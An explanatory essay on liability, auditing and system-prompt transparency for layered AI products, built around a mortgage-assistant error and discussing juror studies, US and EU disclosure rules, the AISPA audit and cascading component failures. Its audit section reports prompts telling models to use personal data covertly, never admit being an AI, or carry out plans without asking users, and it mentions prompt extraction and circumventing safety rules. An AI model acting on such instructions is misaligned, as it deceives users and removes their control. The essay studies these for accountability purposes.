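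Giving notice should move responsibility to the software company only if the company can act on it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act gives duties to downstream companies that may lack sufficiently timely or detailed information, or the technical means to monitor or override an agent. A small integrator that receives forty pages of release notes on the day of an update has formally been told about the change, but cannot test it before customers are affected. With two months of access to both versions, it could run its saved test questions on each, and would have little excuse for ignoring a jump in errors from 5% to 60%.

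### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists often judge liability rules by their effect on future accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law for the principle that liability should fall on the party best placed to reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. This principle avoids much of the argument about blame. Kolt's article similarly proposes considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) also favours holding liable the party best placed to control the risk in advance.

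Suppose, with invented figures, that adding a contract check to the template would cost the software company £2,000, and that training the small model to read notes reliably would cost the developer £500,000. For this product alone, the software company's fix is cheaper. But if 1,000 integrators each had to spend £2,000 to work around the same weakness, they would spend £2 million in total, and one repair by the developer would be cheaper. A court that hears only about the mortgage assistant could easily hold the wrong company responsible.

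In the update case, the developer can probably act most cheaply, because a single notice costs far less than having every integrator test daily for unannounced changes. When a model wrote the faulty instruction, responsibility still belongs to whoever could have prevented or caught the fault most cheaply, which is again likely to be the software company.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that isn't liable for it will tend to invest too little in preventing it. In the replay, a better template reduced errors to 4%, and adding a better model reduced them to 2%. If the software company bore every loss, the developer would gain nothing from improving the model, except perhaps customers who cared about the improvement. Sharing liability addresses this problem, but someone then has to decide how much each party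 bears.

Kolt's two criteria can also conflict. The software company may be best placed to prevent the error but unable to pay thousands of customers, while the developer could easily pay but had no practical way to fix the template.

### Joint liability to the customer

The customer should not have to work out how responsibility is divided, because she dealt with one bank and has no access to the logs, contracts or models. Joint and several liability, which already applies under the Product Liability Directive, lets a victim claim the full amount from any defendant at fault and leaves the companies to divide the cost. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its share.

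Suppose a court found the bank 20% at fault, the software company 50% and the developer 30%. With proportionate liability, the customer would need three successful claims to recover her £280, the smallest for £56. The two rules differ more if the software company goes bankrupt. The table's figures for the joint rule are calculated as if the bank and the developer split the software company's share in proportion to their fault, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as the usual approach in modern American law.

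| Rule | Bank pays | Software company pays | Developer pays | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, all solvent | £56 | £140 | £84 | £280 |
| Proportionate, software company bankrupt | £56 | £0 | £84 | £140 |
| Joint, software company bankrupt | £112 | £0 | £168 | £280 |

Under joint liability, a company with 1% of the fault could have to pay for nearly everything because it is the only one with money. Some American states therefore apply joint liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Nobody in this example has more than 50%, so that compromise would leave the customer with £140 again.

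Joint liability could also ruin a small integrator if customers sued it for an error that a developer's update had caused across thousands of conversations. The integrator could claim the money back from the developer, but perhaps not in time, and its contract might cap what the developer owes. Insurance would help. Blycha and colleagues think strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. An alternative is to let customers claim in full only from the bank and the developer, which can usually afford to wait for repayment.

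Proportionate liability has a further problem when a model wrote the faulty instruction, because some people blame the model. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in scenarios where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

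About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one scenario, which produced 97 judgements with a share of fault to reassign. When participants could no longer blame the AI, some of that share went to the victim or the user in 71 of these judgements, rather than all of it going to the deploying company. This count is high partly because it includes people who simply scaled up the other parties' shares. After adjusting for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements. One participant initially gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the option to blame the AI, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%.

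Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because her own share of fault normally still reduces her compensation. If the mortgage customer's share rose from 10% to 25%, she would lose another £42 with or without joint liability. The study's participants also judged alone, without discussing the case as a jury would. Because the scenarios treated the deployer and the developer as one company, the study gives no guidance on dividing fault between them. Colorado has chosen to divide it according to relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

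Under joint liability, the companies still need one of the other principles to divide the bill. Control, adjusted for what each company should have known, seems the best starting point. It assigns most of the responsibility to the software company in the original case and to the developer in the update case, and it doesn't require estimating the cost of every possible repair.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

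People disagree partly because they use "responsibility" for several duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that Nissenbaum focused on answerability instead. Cooper and colleagues describe answerability using political scientist Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can question it and perhaps impose sanctions. They note that the accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. People may choose it because it can explain what happened or can afford to pay.

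The mortgage error could therefore create separate duties for different parties:

| Duty | Original case | Update case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept blame | Whoever let the template run without a contract check and should have seen the risk | The developer's managers, if they knew the new version read notes worse and gave no warning |
| Explain | The bank to the customer, using the software company's records | The bank to the customer, using the developer's account of the change |
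| Compensate | The bank first, which then claims from the software company | The bank first, which then claims from the developer |

If the developer tested the update carefully and gave proper notice, perhaps nobody deserves much blame for a rare failure. But the customer would still be £280 worse off and entitled to know why.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a formal way to keep such judgements separate. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of party, harmful event and dimension of responsibility. If the dimensions are blame, explanation and compensation, the bank could score 0.1 for blame and 1 for compensation over the same error. The format does not supply a principle for setting these scores.

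Separating the duties may also produce more honest explanations. If the bank compensates customers whoever was at fault, its staff have less reason to keep poor records or hide a mistake. The 9/11 Commission went further and chose not to assign individual blame, saying that it aimed to give the fullest possible account and identify lessons. Thompson objects that the aim of giving a full account is a reason to examine individual responsibility. A similar report on the mortgage error might recommend better templates without mentioning that a particular manager had approved removing the check.

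Thompson proposes making particular people responsible in advance for the design of the organisation. They would monitor how its parts fit together and recommend changes, so that if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame for the next failure. For the mortgage assistant, someone would have to review which templates, models and documents the orchestration layer can combine. Thompson wants these overseers to be knowledgeable and independent, but recognises that these aims conflict. An engineer at the software company understands the routing rules but works for the company that wrote them, while the bank's auditor is more independent but may not be allowed to see them.

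## Who should be allowed to see the instructions and the logs?

The bank's auditor needs access to the software company's records to check how the mortgage assistant combines templates and models. The customer, a regulator and the public also have reasons to see those records, but they need different information. The customer wants to know why she lost £280, and a full list of routing rules would hardly help her.

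### Five readers

| Reader | Purpose | What this reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Notice changes that affect many people | The standing instructions of widely used products, with dated changes |
| User | Understand or challenge an answer | The model that answered, the documents behind the answer, the stored facts about her |
| Business customer | Choose, test and supervise a product | The template, the list of possible models, notice of changes, logs for its own customers |
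| Regulator | Check compliance and investigate harm | The same records for any product under investigation, with test results |
| Independent auditor | Verify what the companies say | Finished prompts for a sample of requests, routing rules, a way to run tests |

If the software company had published its templates, a consumer group might have noticed that the "interest rates" version lacked a contract check. The group would not have found the instruction to assume no early repayment charge, because the lead agent wrote that instruction for a single request. Publishing that text would also have revealed the customer's savings.

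The customer needs only a few facts from the log: a small model answered her, it relied on a table of new mortgages, and it never opened her contract. The bank could tell her this without revealing the template.

A regulator can usually compel a company to hand over records, but an independent auditor depends on a contract or a law that grants access, and so may see only what the company chooses to show.

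### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes, and xAI publishes Grok's on GitHub. Most other developers keep theirs confidential. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) gathered prompts in July 2025 and found nine official ones from Anthropic and four from xAI. For closed products such as ChatGPT, they relied on public collections of prompts that other people had extracted. OpenAI's Model Spec is public, but it is not the text a model receives.

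Even a published prompt may be incomplete. The nine prompts Anthropic published averaged about 11,700 characters. A later collection by Lin and colleagues included a 102,000-character copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt, while another repository's copy had 237,000 characters because it included full descriptions of the model's tools. These figures cover different models and dates, so they do not show how much Anthropic left out, but they do show that "the system prompt" can mean very different amounts of text. Tool descriptions matter to an auditor because they can affect when an agent searches a database or sends an email.

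Publishing prompts lets outsiders follow changes to them. Within a few months, Claude's published prompts went from permitting some sexual or violent creative writing to prohibiting graphic examples. xAI's repository shows several edits to Grok's prompt in one week of July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, it added a line permitting politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. Three days later, it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

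The repository has not always matched what xAI deployed, as the retired instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts that month showed. Nobody outside xAI seems to have checked systematically since then. xAI could attach a hash of the standing prompt to each answer so that readers could compare it with the published file's hash. They would still have to trust xAI to report the right hash, unless attested hardware produced it.

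### US purchasing rules

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily find them. A vendor can show that it is open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, or by offering specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

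The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues guidance to federal agencies, turned the order into two levels of disclosure. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
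- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

None of these has to include the system prompt, and Neumann, Sargeant and Singh note that model and system cards usually omit it. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional list includes system prompts, bias tests, and any classifiers, prompts or filters that a vendor has added to another company's model. A federal housing agency that bought the mortgage assistant could therefore ask the software company for its templates. The list does not include routers or a record of which model answered, but its items are only examples, so an agency could probably ask for these too.

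The order refers to judgements that the end user can readily find, but under the guidance, the documents go to the agency. A civil servant who uses the product every day might never see them.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh object that OMB's guidance covers tests for biased answers but no test of whether a system prompt has its intended effect, as if reading the prompt were enough. They also say the guidance treats prompts as fixed. A footnote in the guidance partly answers this by suggesting that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components, but this wouldn't cover a vendor that only rewords its prompt. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

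OMB also acknowledges that a reseller or integrator can supply only as much as the model's developer is willing to share. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, has been drafting a clause to deal with this. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the draft would have treated system prompts and users' questions as government data.

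A revised draft from June 2026 gives each role in the supply chain its own duties, which contractors must pass on to their subcontractors. It also protects trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* explains. However, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that contractors would still have to answer for AI providers that have no contract with the government. Some of those providers may not know that they are supporting a government contract. The accountability horizon would then work in both directions, since neither the agency nor the developer could see the other.

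### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a model developer can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm.

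Developers that sign the safety chapter must include a specification in their report on each such model. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* lists its contents: the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The model's evaluators should also receive the specification. This is better than disclosure alone because evaluators can compare the text with what the model does.

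The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models, not the AI systems that other companies build on them, so it does not cover the mortgage assistant's template. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh add that the Code does not require a version history for prompts or a new evaluation when a prompt changes, so the disclosed text can soon be out of date.

| | US guidance | EU safety chapter |
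|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| Who reads | The agency | The AI Office and model evaluators |
| Developer's system prompt | If the agency asks | Part of every specification |
| Integrator's prompt | If the agency asks | Outside the chapter |
| Later changes | Agencies should consider asking about new features | No change log |

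An integrator gets more help from the transparency chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an information site about the Act, signatories promise to keep their model documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build on the model. The site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Commission's powers, in force since 2 August 2026, to demand information and access to models. The bank has no such power and would have to rely on what the software company passes on.

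### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh sorted 1,309 real system prompts into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then surveyed 109 English-speaking people, explaining what system prompts are, showing examples on each topic, and asking about benefits, risks, transparency and control.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you want transparency? | 68% definitely, 21% in some situations, 11% no |
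| When? | 60% at first use, 55% after updates, 55% in the settings |
| In what form? | The complete prompt was most popular (27%), then a summary of it (23%) |
| Do you want influence over the prompt? | 79% wanted some, but only 8% chose unrestricted editing |

People who wanted transparency only in some situations mentioned legal, medical and financial advice, and cases where the AI had refused a harmless request. On that view, the mortgage customer should be able to see the instructions, even if someone asking for a recipe doesn't need to.

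Of the participants, 73% accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% accepted possible misuse. Far fewer were persuaded by companies' concerns about their brands or legal liability. One participant agreed that transparency could be a problem for the AI company but said this was not their concern.

The sample was small, and 78% of respondents used AI at least several times a week. The survey also recorded what people said just after reading an explanation, when they could ask for transparency without giving anything up. It does not show how many would open a prompt in the settings, or whether reading it would help them judge an answer.

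### Secrecy, disclosure and tiered access

Companies keep prompts secret mainly because a competitor could copy a template that took months to write, and because someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for a request that gets around it.

The first reason is stronger for an integrator than for a model developer. If a rival copies a developer's prompt, the developer still has its model, but the templates may be a large part of what the mortgage software company sells. The second reason is weaker than it looks because attackers can often extract a prompt anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps it from customers and journalists.

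The case for secrecy also depends on the passage. Lin and colleagues found a prompt that instructed a model to work a user's personal information into its answers without revealing this. Users would learn a great deal from seeing that line, and it would help an attacker very little. Publishing a precise description of how a bank's assistant detects fraud, however, would mostly help attackers. Companies should therefore have to justify secrecy for particular passages instead of whole prompts.

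Disclosure has limits, since a prompt is a poor guide to behaviour and publishing one does not oblige anybody to fix it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability, describes transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence". It also warns that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

Tiered access gives each group of readers a different amount of detail. Neumann, Pi and Singh suggest a short "Prompt Quick Guide" for users, with the full text available in the settings. The company would also keep a change log recording what changed, when, why and who approved it. For a product with real trade secrets, the company could instead share the full text with business customers under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators and auditors would see everything, including the security rules.

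The weakness of this compromise is that the company writes the summary and may leave out embarrassing instructions. An auditor who reads the full prompt can check for such omissions. If the company publishes a hash of the full prompt next to the summary, the auditor can also confirm that the summary is for the version they read.

### AISPA's confidential audits

Lin and colleagues propose a formal version of this check, called AISPA. A developer would submit its system prompt to an independent auditor before launch. The prompt would stay confidential, but the public could see whether it had passed. If it failed, the developer would receive a report on what to change.

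The auditor divides the prompt into short passages, usually single sentences, and labels the relevant ones as protective (+1) or problematic (−1) for users. The labels cover eight areas: honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, user control, unsafe requests, harm prevention and fairness. An instruction never to admit to being an AI scores −1 in the first area. The auditor does not label instructions that only define the product's function.

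To test the method, Lin and colleagues applied it to prompts from 88 commercial products in three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels, with instructions to include doubtful cases.
2. Six trained people rejected weak proposals and added passages the model had missed.
3. Three experts settled the final labels. A problematic label needed all three to agree, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

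This produced 2,420 labels, 2,346 protective and 74 problematic. (The paper's abstract gives the number of instructions as 3,249.) Only 3% of the labels were problematic, but they appeared in 34 of the 88 products. Nearly all products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one in every area. User control had the most problems, often because a coding assistant's prompt told it to carry out its plan without asking first.

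The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline. One was an instruction to the model never to suggest ending a conversation. That might make a companion app more pleasant, or harder to leave for someone already too attached to it.

Anthropic averaged 62.3 protective instructions per product and 0.1 problematic ones, the best result on both measures. At Venice, problematic instructions outnumbered protective ones by 3 to 2. These rankings need some caution because counting instructions favors long prompts and does not show whether the model obeys them. The first round also used a model from Anthropic, which ranked first. People checked the model's proposals, so this does not prove bias, but a formal audit should not rely on a model from a company under review.

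The study tested the checklist but not the confidential process around it. No company submitted a prompt, so Lin and colleagues used leaked or public copies, and only 50 of the 88 had a counterpart for the same product in another collection. A real scheme would also need a way to confirm that the approved prompt is the one in use, and rules for which later edits require a new audit.

The mortgage assistant would probably have passed AISPA. Its "interest rates" template contained no harmful sentence but lacked an instruction that mattered only for certain questions. The lead agent wrote the false assumption long after any pre-launch audit.

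### Failures that pass between components

In the 2026 conference paper *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the way components affect one another along a supply chain. In their example, an employee tells a mental health chatbot provided by their employer, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report, turning a passing complaint into a workplace mental health case.

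Each part could pass its own audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outside service tested its classifier on single messages and found that it wrongly detects a crisis in 2% of ordinary ones. When the classifier also receives the extra messages from the database, the rate rises to 20%. For every 10,000 ordinary messages, the employer expects 200 false reports and gets 2,000. Yet the database works correctly, the classifier's published figure is accurate for single messages, and the language model responds properly to the crisis label it receives.

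An audit of the finished chatbot could show that it files too many reports, but not why. Auditors who see only the conversation might blame the language model, since it wrote the alarming reply. Open weights would not help much, because the problem arose before the model received any input.

Neumann and Singh call for methods that follow data across the points where components meet, and for tests that vary the configuration of the whole system. Their paper makes the argument without trying such an audit. For the chatbot, an auditor would need at least:

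- a request number that appears in every company's log, so that one message can be followed from start to finish;
- the version of each component that was running at the time;
- permission to send test messages through the whole system, with and without the database's additions;
- the same right of access at every company, under one confidentiality agreement.

The last item is the hardest to get. The employer can demand access from its direct suppliers, but the outside service may be a supplier's supplier. Each contract would have to pass the auditor's rights on to the next company, much as the GSA's draft passes on its duties. Agents that choose their own tools make this harder, because an agent may bring in a company that no contract mentions. An integrator could restrict its agents to suppliers that have accepted the audit terms, though this would make the agents somewhat less flexible.

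### The privacy cost of full logs

The records most useful to an auditor are also the most intrusive. A full log from the mortgage assistant is sensitive, and one from the mental health chatbot would be far more so. Every extra reader or copy increases the chance of a leak.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, all users had to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation refused those terms and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. A bank customer is in a weaker position. If the mortgage assistant ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would keep her financial details and the software company's template for 30 days, and she might not know that Anthropic was involved.

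Holding private data for even thirty days raises privacy concerns, but an investigation may need the records for longer. The customer might not question the £1,080 charge until she reviews her mortgage four months later, when her fixed rate ends. Anthropic's copy would be gone by then, and even while it existed, the bank would not automatically have had a right to read it. The bank and the software company therefore need their own records, and they can limit the harm from keeping them in several ways.

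**Redaction** removes personal details before storage. If software blanked out every amount in the mortgage log, an investigator could still read the instruction to assume no charge, but nobody could recalculate the £1,080 or rerun the same request. Replacing names and account numbers while keeping the amounts would preserve more evidence, though an unusual combination of amounts might still identify someone.

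Hashing lets an investigator check a surviving copy after the original text is gone, but a hash does not always keep that text secret. If a field contains only a whole number of pounds up to £1 million, a computer can quickly hash every possible value and find the match. Hashing a long prompt as a whole, or using a secret key, makes such guessing much harder.

Time limits on storage reduce the amount of data at risk. The software company could keep model names, template versions and routing reasons for years, since most of these reveal little about a customer. It could delete the full text sooner, unless someone complains first. Until then, only named investigators would have access to the text, and the system would record each time they used it.

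The customer could also receive a copy of the full record, including the documents and instructions behind the answer, with any real trade secrets blanked out. The bank would keep a keyed hash of that copy after deleting the text. If she complained two years later, she could hand the copy back, and the bank could check that nobody had changed it.
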